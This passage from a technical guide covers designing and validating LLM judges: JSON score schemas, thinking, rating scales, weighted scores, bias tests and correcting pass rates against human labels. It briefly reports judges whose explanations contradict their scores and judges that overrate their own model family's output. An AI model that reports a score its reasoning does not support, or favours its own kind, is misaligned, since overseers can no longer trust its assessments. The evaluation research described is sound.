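| Problems | 500 competition maths problems of mixed difficulty | 100 from the hardest level |
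| JSON fields | Reasoning, then answer | About 25 kinds of field, with seven for every step |
| Enforcement | Tested with and without | None |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy in free form | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy in JSON | 92.9% without enforcement, 94.8% with it | 52.5% |

The token limit accounts for most of the gap. Fan's schema required a restatement of the problem, a list of pitfalls, a check on every step and much else before the final answer. Haiku ran out of tokens on 49% of the problems, and nearly all of the truncated responses were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same prompt reached 84.0%, compared with 80.7% for detailed prose. The prose answers had a lower token limit, though, which may have cut some of them off too.

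The size of the schema also matters. In Fan's own tests, Haiku scored 90.3% when the schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, compared with 86.0% for free-form answers in the same batch. So where their setups are similar, the studies agree that Haiku 4.5 can solve maths problems in a small JSON format without a measurable loss of accuracy.

If the explanation comes first, the score is at the end of the record and is lost when the judge runs out of tokens. A high token limit and a request for an explanation of one or two sentences should prevent most of this truncation.

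GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence that format itself affects accuracy. It scored 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the long JSON prompt. It never reached the token limit, and raising the limit made almost no difference. Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for a limited capacity, and that a model near the edge of its ability has no spare capacity. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did fall as the schema grew, from 58% to 47% to 36%. But prompt length, the number of fields and the depth of nesting all increased together, as Fan acknowledges, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

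Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that was supposed to have capacity to spare, scored 93% with the long schema in one batch of tests, then 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Its results in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change on Anthropic's servers, which is possible, but an unexplained drop as large as the study's main effects makes it hard to conclude that strong models are safe with a long schema.

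Fan's evidence on the strongest model is thin too. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Of the 133 problems, it got ten right only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The gap on science questions was similar, at 4 points, and also not significant. Combining the two gives p = 0.024, but Fan presents that test as exploratory because it was added after the results were known. There was no difference on a much harder set of 500 maths problems.

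The small schemas in both studies are the closest comparison for a score record with four or five fields. Results with those schemas suggest little or no loss with a recent commercial model and a loss of several points with a small open one. Nearly all of these results come from problems with a single right answer, so they may not hold for grading. A team can run its own test by having the judge grade the same few hundred replies in prose and in JSON, then comparing both sets of scores with human scores. Any field that nobody reads is worth deleting first.

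### Two calls, or thinking before the record

If formatting does hurt, the usual remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it writes the record. One way is to make two calls. In the first, the judge receives the question, the reply and the policy page, and writes a prose assessment that ends with a score. In the second, a model turns the assessment into JSON.

Lee and colleagues compared this two-call method with a single formatted call in 72 combinations of open model, task and format. Two calls were significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The second call makes the wait longer and, by their estimate, roughly doubles the number of tokens.

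Judging can take fewer tokens than that, because the second call doesn't need the policy page. If the prompt is 3,000 tokens and the assessment is 300, the first call uses 3,300 tokens. A second call that reads the assessment plus 150 tokens of instructions and writes a 40-token record adds 490 tokens, or about 15%.

Leaving out the original material also prevents the second model from grading the reply again. In the study, the second call included the task as well as the first answer. The final accuracy was sometimes higher than that of the free-form answers, so the second call may have been correcting them as well as copying. Such corrections are welcome in maths, but in a score record they could leave a 4 in the `score` field and an assessment that supports a 2. If the judge reliably ends its assessment with a line such as "Score: 2", a program can compare that digit with the one in the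 record and flag any mismatch. The program could also build the record itself, which would make the second call unnecessary.

Fan tried a cheaper version, in which the model reasons in prose and then writes JSON in the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 57%. But the JSON in this version was also much smaller than in the long schema, so reasoning first may not explain the whole gain. The method can't be used with schema-enforced output, because the service would block the prose.

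The alternative is built-in thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning separately before it begins the answer. The constraint applies only to the answer, so the model can reason in free text and still return a valid record from a single call. Lee and colleagues found that thinking significantly improved accuracy in 43 of the same 72 combinations and significantly reduced it in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, though part of that must come from thinking itself, since it also improved many of the free-form answers. For all six open models, formatted answers to maths problems came within about 3 points of free-form ones when both used thinking. Thinking didn't repair the loss in writing quality, and on logic puzzles it made 8 of 24 combinations worse.

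Thinking also takes time and costs money. According to Anthropic's current guide to the feature, *Thinking*, customers pay for thinking tokens at the output rate, and these tokens count towards the response's token limit. A limit of 200 tokens would be plenty for the headphones record alone, but a judge that thinks first could use it up before writing the opening brace.

On Anthropic's recent models, thinking is on by default, and on some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers can't turn it off. This makes field order less important, because even a score at the top of the record can depend on reasoning that came before it. The order still matters because Claude decides how much to think and may skip thinking on requests it treats as simple, which could include a lot of routine grading. Putting the explanation first covers those cases and requires no extra output. Forcing a tool call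 makes the order more important, because on models that accept forced calls, the response begins with the call and contains no thinking. Several of the newest Claude models reject forced calls.

### What reasoning a developer can store

A team that relies on Claude's thinking can't log the original reasoning next to the score, because Anthropic never returns that text. At most, it returns a summary written by a different model. On recent models, the developer has to request the summary by setting `display` to "summarized". Otherwise the thinking block arrives with an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer can send back in a later turn but can't read.

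According to Anthropic, the summary preserves the key ideas of the reasoning. Customers can't check this because they never see the original. They pay for the tokens in the full reasoning, so the output token count in the record won't match the text in the log, and this mismatch isn't a bug.

Adding a field called `reasoning` to the schema isn't a reliable way around this, because of the "reasoning_extraction" refusals described earlier. Anthropic's warning about them covers six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A safer field asks only about the material that the judge is grading:

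```json
"explanation": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "In one or two sentences, name the statement in the reply and the passage in the policy that decide the score."
}
```

OpenAI and Google also began offering summaries of their models' reasoning through their APIs in 2025. The rules vary between models and change often, so a team should check the documentation for its exact model, and again when it upgrades.

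Open-weight models are the exception, because a team that runs one on its own servers can store every token it generates, including its thinking. Lee and colleagues used this access for an analysis that nobody outside Anthropic could repeat on Claude. They searched the thinking text for words such as "JSON" and "format", and found them in 3% of sentences or fewer.

These texts have different authors and different positions relative to the score, so they shouldn't all go into one column called "reasoning":

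| Text | Author | Position | What the developer can store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation field above the score | The judge | Before the score | All of it |
| Explanation field below the score | The judge | After the score | All of it |
| Prose assessment from a separate first call | The judge | Before the score | All of it |
| Claude's thinking | The judge | Before the score | A summary by another model, or nothing |
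| Thinking from an open-weight model on the team's own servers | The judge | Before the score | All of it |

It also helps to store the schema version and whether the response contained any thinking. If a team moves the explanation above the score in March and the average score drops in April, the drop may come from the new order rather than from worse replies.

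## Choosing a scale and reading a score from it

The headphones judge picks a score from 1 to 5. Its schema could instead allow only yes or no, or any whole number up to 100, or the prompt could show the judge two replies and ask which is better. This choice determines which differences between replies are recorded. A model may also judge the same text differently when only the answer format changes.

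### Four kinds of scale

| Format | What the judge does | What the record loses | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | Decides whether one stated condition holds | How serious a failure is | Rules with a clear line, such as whether the reply contradicts the policy |
| Short labelled scale | Matches the reply to one of about five descriptions | Differences between replies at the same level | Tracking quality over time |
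| 0 to 100 | Picks a number, usually with only the ends described | Little in theory, but most values go unused | Few cases, unless tests show that the judge uses the range |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two replies | How good either reply is | Comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same questions |

A longer scale produces fewer ties, but it doesn't necessarily put more answers in the right order. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score answers one at a time on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale. The answers came in pairs, and GPT-4 had already marked one of each pair as better. With Llama 70B, the longer scale cut ties from 42.5% of pairs to 27.1%. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 50.1% to 61.2%, but the share in the wrong order also rose, from 7.4% to 11.7%. If a tie counts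 as half right, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 74.8%, the largest gain among the 12 judges. Five judges became slightly less accurate.

A yes/no check gives even less detail. Girrbach and colleagues also asked judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For four of the judges, this score ordered pairs about as well as a 10-point score, with average accuracy within 4 points either way. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded reference ratings less well. A yes/no question works best when the condition has only two outcomes.

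Pairwise choices suit strong judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o identified the preferred answer 90.5% of the time when it saw both answers and 88.0% when it scored each separately. On another benchmark, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 81.6% to 33.4%, worse than guessing, when it had to choose between two answers without explaining first.

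The order of the replies also affects pairwise verdicts, so each pair needs two calls, one in each order. Suppose the judge gives reply A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Counting verdicts produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65 and a clear win. With Llama-3.1-8B and a format that allowed ties, averaging the probabilities before picking a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. The number of calls grows quickly, though. Comparing every pair among 100 replies in both orders takes 9,900 calls, while scoring each reply once takes 100.

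### Writing anchors for support replies

An anchor is a description that tells the judge what a point on the scale means. "4 = good" is a poor anchor because the judge still has to decide what counts as good. For the support replies, the anchors can describe what would happen to a customer who followed the advice:

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No statement conflicts with the policy | Gives the correct 30-day return period |
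| 4 | An error wouldn't change what the customer does | Uses an old name for the returns page |
| 3 | An error could cost the customer time, but not money or a right | Links to the wrong form |
| 2 | One error could cost the customer money or a right | Gives 60 days where the policy gives 30 |
| 1 | Two or more errors could cost the customer money or a right | Gives 60 days and promises free return postage that the policy excludes |
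| cannot_judge | The policy page is missing or doesn't cover the question | The customer asks about a repair |

The prompt should also say that the lowest matching score applies, because a reply can contain both a harmless error and a costly one. These anchors measure only accuracy, so a rude reply with the right return period still gets a 5. A team that cares about tone needs a separate field for it.

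Before the anchors are used, two people can test them by scoring the same 30 replies. Where they disagree, the wording probably needs work, and a judge would have the same trouble with it. The replies they disagreed about make good examples for the prompt.

Fuller definitions seem to make judges more consistent. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, gave judges either no definition of the criterion, a short phrase or a paragraph. Repeated scores generally agreed more closely when the definition was longer, although the pattern wasn't clear in every case. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open 7-billion-parameter models, all now old. The definitions also described the criterion as a whole rather than each score, so the result is only indirect evidence that anchors help.

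### Clustering on a scale from 0 to 100

Models use few of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1%. No model used more than 28 different values. Measured by entropy, the ratings carried about as much information as a scale with two to four equally common values.

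Dai and Wang then changed the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. On a scale from 0 to 73, about a fifth of the values are multiples of five, yet 71% to 83% of the ratings fell on them. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the ratings still clustered near 100. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. An enum would block these out-of-range ratings, but it wouldn't make the remaining values more informative.

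Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best. They compared scales using meta-d', which measures how well high confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning not at all. GPT-5.2's meta-d' was 1.84 on the 0–100 scale and 1.92 on the 0–20 scale. All seven models in this test, including one added for it, did significantly better on the 0–20 scale. The shortest scale, 0 to 5, did worst, but the method may have put it at a disadvantage. Confidence counted as high only above 90% or 95% of the maximum, so on the 0–5 scale only a 5 counted as high.

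These are confidence ratings for questions with known answers, and Dai and Wang don't claim that the results extend to open-ended text, but the clustering probably carries over to quality scores. Wang and colleagues had judges rate answers on scales of 9 and 99 points. On the longer scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell only from 35% to 24%. Ties should be rare on a 99-point scale. Clustering on round numbers would explain why they weren't, although the published results don't break down which scores the judges chose.

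The advantage of 0–20 is much less likely to carry over from confidence scores to grades. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges' grades agreed most closely with people's on a 0–5 scale, the range that did worst for confidence.

Quality scores also bunch together on short scales, where round numbers can't explain it. On the 1–10 scale, two of the strongest judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study gave an average between 7 and 8 even to answers that GPT-4 had marked as worse. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Adding more points to the scale won't fix that. If 90% of support replies get a 5, the team could split the top anchor, for example by reserving 5 for replies that also mention every condition the customer has to meet.

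A count of how often each score appears in a few hundred records will reveal both problems.

### When the answer format changes the verdict

Lee, Hong and Thorne also had the same judges rate the same texts in four formats: 1–5, 1–10, yes or no, and five labels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Ratings on the two numeric scales agreed better with each other than the 1–5 ratings did with the labels, even though the labels also have five levels. Yes/no answers agreed poorly with the 1–10 ratings for every criterion tested.

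Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the cause inside the models. In their example, Gemma-3-12B reads two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake and rates their similarity 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked instead whether they are similar. The two answers don't clearly conflict, because someone could consistently call a 3 "not similar". However, the dataset's human raters scored the pair as highly similar, so the yes/no answer was wrong and the rating was too low.

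Their explanation is that the model judges in two stages. A shared stage, which they call the Latent Evaluator, assesses the text's quality. A later stage, the Task Formatter, turns that judgement into a digit or a word, with a separate formatter for each output format. If this is right, the conversion can go wrong even when the judgement stays the same.

To find the stages, Feldhus and colleagues built pairs of inputs with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They estimated how much each connection between the model's internal components contributed to the difference in rating, then did the same with yes/no versions of the prompts. Connections that mattered in both formats belong to the shared stage, and those that mattered in only one belong to a formatter. They tested five open-weight models (Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1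 8B) on judging grammar, logical consistency, similarity, helpfulness and review sentiment.

They then changed the models' internal activity to test the explanation:

- **Restoring connections.** They ran each model on the wrong-answer input and restored the most important connections to their values from the other input. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.
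- **Switching components off.** Disabling the shared stage destroyed the ratings. In four models, it generally did less damage to factual knowledge than disabling an equally large random set of components. In Gemma-3-12B, it did more damage on several tests, so the stage isn't purely for judging there.
- **Steering.** They took the internal change that separates good from bad grammar and added it while the model rated logical consistency. Qwen2.5-7B's average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94.
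- **Transfer between formats.** They copied the shared stage's activity from a prompt that deserved a 5 into a yes/no prompt that deserved a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer flipped to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks.

The transfer test is the most direct evidence for the explanation, and it mostly failed outside Qwen2.5-7B. In 11 of the other 19 combinations with results, fewer than 10% of answers flipped. Feldhus and colleagues argue that in those models the formatter doesn't respond to activity copied from another format. The test could also have failed because the models represent the judgement differently in each format. Steering gives some support to this second reading, because a change taken from yes/no prompts didn't reliably raise similarity ratings in any of the five models. The evidence for a shared stage is therefore good for one small model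 and suggestive for the rest, and none of it covers the large commercial models that many companies use as judges.

Whatever causes the inconsistency, a team that replaces its 1–5 score with a pass/fail check can't assume that "pass" means 4 or above. It can score the same few hundred replies in both formats to see which scores correspond to a pass and how often the two formats disagree.

### The probability-weighted score

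The probability-weighted score is the kind of average used in the earlier example, where 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 gave 34. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text with GPT-4, introduced it for LLM judges. If the headphones judge puts 0.30 on 3, 0.50 on 4 and 0.20 on 5, its most likely score is 4 and its weighted score is:

```
3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.9
```

Another reply might get probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 on the same scores. Its most likely score is also 4, but its weighted score is 4.4, so the two replies no longer tie.

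The probabilities must come from the position where the judge writes the score. If the probabilities of the possible scores don't add up to 1, the software renormalises them before using them. It should store the probability of "cannot_judge" separately, since that option has no number. Scales that go up to 10 need an extra check, because some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0". The probability of the token "1" then includes both the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 10.

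Weighting clearly helps a judge put answers in order. Wang and colleagues compared the weighted score with the most likely one for four judges on two sets of human-annotated preference data, and the weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, weighting raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% on one set and from 80.5% to 83.2% on the other. Nearly all of the 4-point gain on the first set came from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted score got 72% of those right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That adds 0.17 × 22 percentage points, or about 3.7 points.

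There is less evidence that weighting brings individual scores closer to human ones. Feldhus and colleagues found that weighting raised rank correlation with human labels in 14 of 15 comparisons, though most gains were small. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, weighting improved three judges' accuracy at ordering pairs by 4 to 6 points but changed their average correlations with reference ratings by at most 0.01. Weighting also failed for two models. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on pairs fell from 74% to 64%, and Prometheus didn't follow the prompt at all.

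Putting the explanation first reduces the benefit, because a judge that has already written its reasons usually puts nearly all the probability on one score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking for a brief explanation first cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half. Its weighted score then did slightly worse, at 87.4% against 88.0% without an explanation, and the three small judges lost between 7 and 11 points. These tests don't settle the question of field order, because they used only one explanation prompt in each setting and one explanation per judgement, which leaves out variation between explanations.

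### Averaging repeated runs

Some commercial APIs don't return token probabilities, or return them only for certain models or for the few most likely tokens. A team can instead run the judge several times on the same reply and average the scores. The average also reflects the variation between explanations, since the judge writes a new one each time.

Averaging runs only helps if the runs can differ. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, so every run of the example would normally return a 4. At 1 it picks tokens according to the model's own probabilities, and the average score approaches 3.9 as the number of runs grows.

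Individual scores in that example have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the average of n runs has a standard error of 0.7/√n, or 0.31 for five runs and 0.16 for twenty. Telling the 3.9 reply from the 4.4 reply therefore takes about twenty runs of each. A team that only wants the monthly average over thousands of replies can score each reply once, because the random errors largely cancel out.

Averaging even a few runs can help weak judges. Lee, Hong and Thorne averaged five runs at a temperature of 1, and the correlation with GPT-4's scores rose in 19 of 20 combinations of judge and criterion. For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 0.42 to 0.52 on harmlessness. These gains show closer agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

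## Testing whether scores are repeatable and correct

A judge can give the same reply the same wrong score every time. Running it again shows only whether its scores are stable, so a team that wants to know whether they're correct also needs scores from people. Collecting those first makes sense because every later test can use the same replies.

| Test | What the team does | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
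| Label | Has people score a sample | Criteria that people read differently |
| Repeat | Runs the judge several times on the same input | Random variation |
| Swap | Shows the same two candidates in the opposite order | Position bias |
| Reword | Changes the wording, length or layout but not the quality | Sensitivity to style |
| Replace | Has another model judge the same replies | Results that depend on the choice of judge |
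| Compare | Checks the judge's scores against the human labels | Wrong scores |

### Labelling a sample

Two people score 100 support replies using the same anchors as the judge, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. They settle disagreements by a rule they chose beforehand, such as asking a third person. The team should keep each person's original labels, because the agreement between the two people gives a realistic target for the judge.

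The rule for counting agreement with experts can change the result a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, cites a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

If the team adjusts the prompt until the judge does well on these replies, or copies some of them into the prompt as examples, it needs fresh replies for the final comparison.

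### Repeating each judgement

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and covered facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Nine people also scored the answers.

LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their average scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA, the more consistent of the two, scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen 9.5 points too high. Disagreement among the nine human scorers can't explain the low correlations, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967. Length doesn't explain them either, since controlling for it changed the correlations by less than 0.03.

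These correlations are a poor guide to current judges, which are far more capable, but any model can score consistently without scoring correctly.

### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two replies may favour one because of its position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on four datasets. They measured position bias on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be hard for judges. When the replies swapped places, the smallest Qwen model changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%.

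If one answer is better, a judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. A flip rate of 14.7% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 7%, which can be calculated without human labels. Randomising the order stops one chatbot from benefiting from its position throughout a comparison, but it doesn't correct the individual verdicts.

The headphones judge sees one reply at a time, so its team can skip this test.

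### Rewording and reformatting

For the next test, the team edits a reply without changing its quality, then checks whether the score changes. The team might add polite filler, remove blank lines or rephrase a sentence. Someone has to read the new version, because a small edit can change the facts. For example, replacing "within 30 days" with "within a month" changes the return period.

The best-known problem is that an answer's length can affect its score. Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 54.7% for the smallest Qwen model and about 13% for MiniMax.

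Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released open-source software that generates these tests, and ran it on four judges and four benchmarks. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful requests, and PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. On these three, the judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. This table gives the average share of scores that matched the expected one:

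| Change to the text | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated as it was) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three versions) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrases do, but only the HarmBench results clearly support this. On the essays, the judges did no worse after most layout changes than on unchanged text, and on FORTRESS, paraphrases disrupted them more than layout changes did. Most tests used only about ten texts, so a single text can move a judge's result by ten points.

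Comparing the judge's scores with an expected score can also mislead. If the expected score was 4, a judge that gave an essay a 3 both before and after the change would fail the test, even though the change didn't affect its score. It's more informative to count how often the judge's score changes from its original, then subtract how often it changes when the input stays the same.

The last row of the table checks whether a score changes when it should. For the headphones reply, the team would change "30 days" to "60 days" and expect the score to fall from 5 to 2. The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, applies this idea to transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations the software had inserted, while the other three judges caught 14. People had to correct 14 of those 16 transcripts before the test, so a team shouldn't assume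 a model can write its test cases unaided.

### When the score and the explanation disagree

Dev and colleagues had planned to use Sonnet 4.5 on AgentHarm too, but in early runs its written reasoning often conflicted with its structured score. They replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 and didn't see the problem in any other model they tested. Their observation is a reason to check for such conflicts, but they give no rate, so we can't use it to estimate how common the conflicts are.

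A conflict might look like this:

```json
{
  "explanation": "The reply gives 60 days, but the policy gives 30.",
  "score": 5
}
```

The record fits its schema, but under the anchors its explanation matches a score of 2. To find records whose scores and explanations conflict, the team can hide the scores, give a person the explanations and ask which score each one supports. A second model can do this for a larger sample if a person checks some of its answers. The team can then use the human labels to see whether the score or the explanation is usually right. Until someone has checked this, it would be a mistake to replace every conflicting score with the one its explanation implies.

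When scores conflict with their explanations mostly in one direction, the wording of the prompt may be the cause. For example, if the question is "Does the reply break the policy?", "yes" means a failure, and a judge could easily write "yes" for a reply it has just praised.

### Replacing the judge

Scoring the same replies with a second model shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. This test also matters when a provider retires a model and the team has to switch.

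A newer or larger judge isn't always better. In Yang and colleagues' study, Qwen's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference between these two sizes was statistically significant on two datasets, and no other difference between neighbouring Qwen sizes or MiniMax releases was significant on any. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly lower than the smallest one on two datasets. A team that changes judges should therefore run both on the same labelled replies before putting the old and new scores on one chart.

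Some teams take a majority vote of several judgements, often called a jury. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly and found that its errors were strongly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax on LLMBar. Under their statistical model, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce that 89.6% to about 80.5%, so the two extra calls would add only half a percentage point. Mixing model families also helped less than it would if errors were independent. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports that, in safety ratings for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis, a jury of three models agreed with people no better than its best member did.

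The software that runs the judge can also change the result. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by 29 to 32 points when the smallest Qwen model was paired with a much stronger judge. But when the software couldn't parse a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It didn't store the raw responses, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

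The way software counts missing or unreadable scores can change the reported pass rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records have no readable score, and the judge passes 540 of the other 900, or 60%. The dashboard will show 64% if the software counts the 100 as passes, and 54% if it counts them as failures. The safest choice is to store no score for those records and report how many there are.

### Does a judge favour its own model's text?

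Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to overrate text from its own model or model family. It matters if the company's chatbot and its judge both run on, say, GPT models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on yes/no criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. It measured how often a judge wrongly passed a failure in its own output, then divided this by the rate for unrelated models' output. On the code tests, the ratio was significantly above 1 for most judges, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, so its ratio probably comes from very few errors on other models' code. On the instruction-following tests, the effect was significant for only two judges. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective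 criteria, self-preference shifted some models' scores by as much as 10 points. A committee of five judges from different families reduced the bias in the instruction-following tests but did not remove it.

Other work suggests that much of the apparent bias is ordinary error. A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 30% chance of being the better one, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Only about half of the earlier findings they rechecked remained statistically significant with this comparison.

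Pombal and colleagues say their result holds when they control for difficulty, so the bias appears to be real for some judges, but its size is uncertain. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably reduce it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning effort on the instruction-following tests. Using a judge from a different family is simpler. If that isn't possible, the team can compare the judge's errors on its own family's replies with its errors on other replies that contain the same mistakes.

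### Comparing the judge with people

Suppose the team counts a 4 or 5 as a pass. People pass 80 of the 100 labelled replies, and so does the judge:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

```
agreement        = (70 + 10) / 100             = 0.80
chance agreement = 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20   = 0.68
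Cohen's kappa    = (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68)  = 0.375
sensitivity      = 70 / 80                     = 0.875
specificity      = 10 / 20                     = 0.50
```

A judge can reach 80% agreement with a rater by passing every reply, if the rater passes 80% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the judge gets from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. Chance agreement is what the judge and rater would reach if each kept the same pass rate, say 80%, but chose which replies to pass at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the judge that passes everything scores 0.

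Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The specificity of 0.50 is the most worrying figure here, because it means the judge passes half of the bad replies.

Kappa depends on the share of replies that are good. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a batch in which people would pass 95%, agreement would rise to 86% and kappa would fall to 0.20. A team should report sensitivity and specificity along with kappa, especially when it compares results from different batches. Weighted kappa suits the full 1-to-5 scores better because it counts a 4 in place of a 5 as a smaller error than a 1 in place of a 5.

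Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with people on legal answers from GPT-4o. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the other cases, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it lacked detail. The published counts give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and people accepted 72%, so the raw score understated GPT-4o's performance by about 10 points.

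### Correcting a pass rate

The judge now passes 65% of a new batch of replies. Some of those are bad replies that it missed, and some of the replies it failed were good. If the error rates from the labelled sample still apply, the team can work backwards to the true pass rate:

```
65% = true rate × 0.875 + (1 - true rate) × 0.50

true rate = (0.65 + 0.50 - 1) / (0.875 + 0.50 - 1)
          = 0.15 / 0.375
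          = 40%
```

If 400 of 1,000 replies are good, and the judge passes 350 of those and 300 of the 600 bad ones, it passes 650 in total.

In the labelled sample, the judge and the people had the same pass rate only because 10 errors in one direction cancelled 10 in the other, so the judge's raw pass rate still needs correction. When quality falls, there are more bad replies for the judge to miss, and the raw rate falls more slowly than the true rate. With these error rates, the raw rate should never go below 50%, even if every reply is bad. A raw rate of 40% on a large batch would mean that the error rates had changed or that the sample had measured them badly.

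Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the new batch and the labelled sample. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals built from the raw rate almost never contained it.

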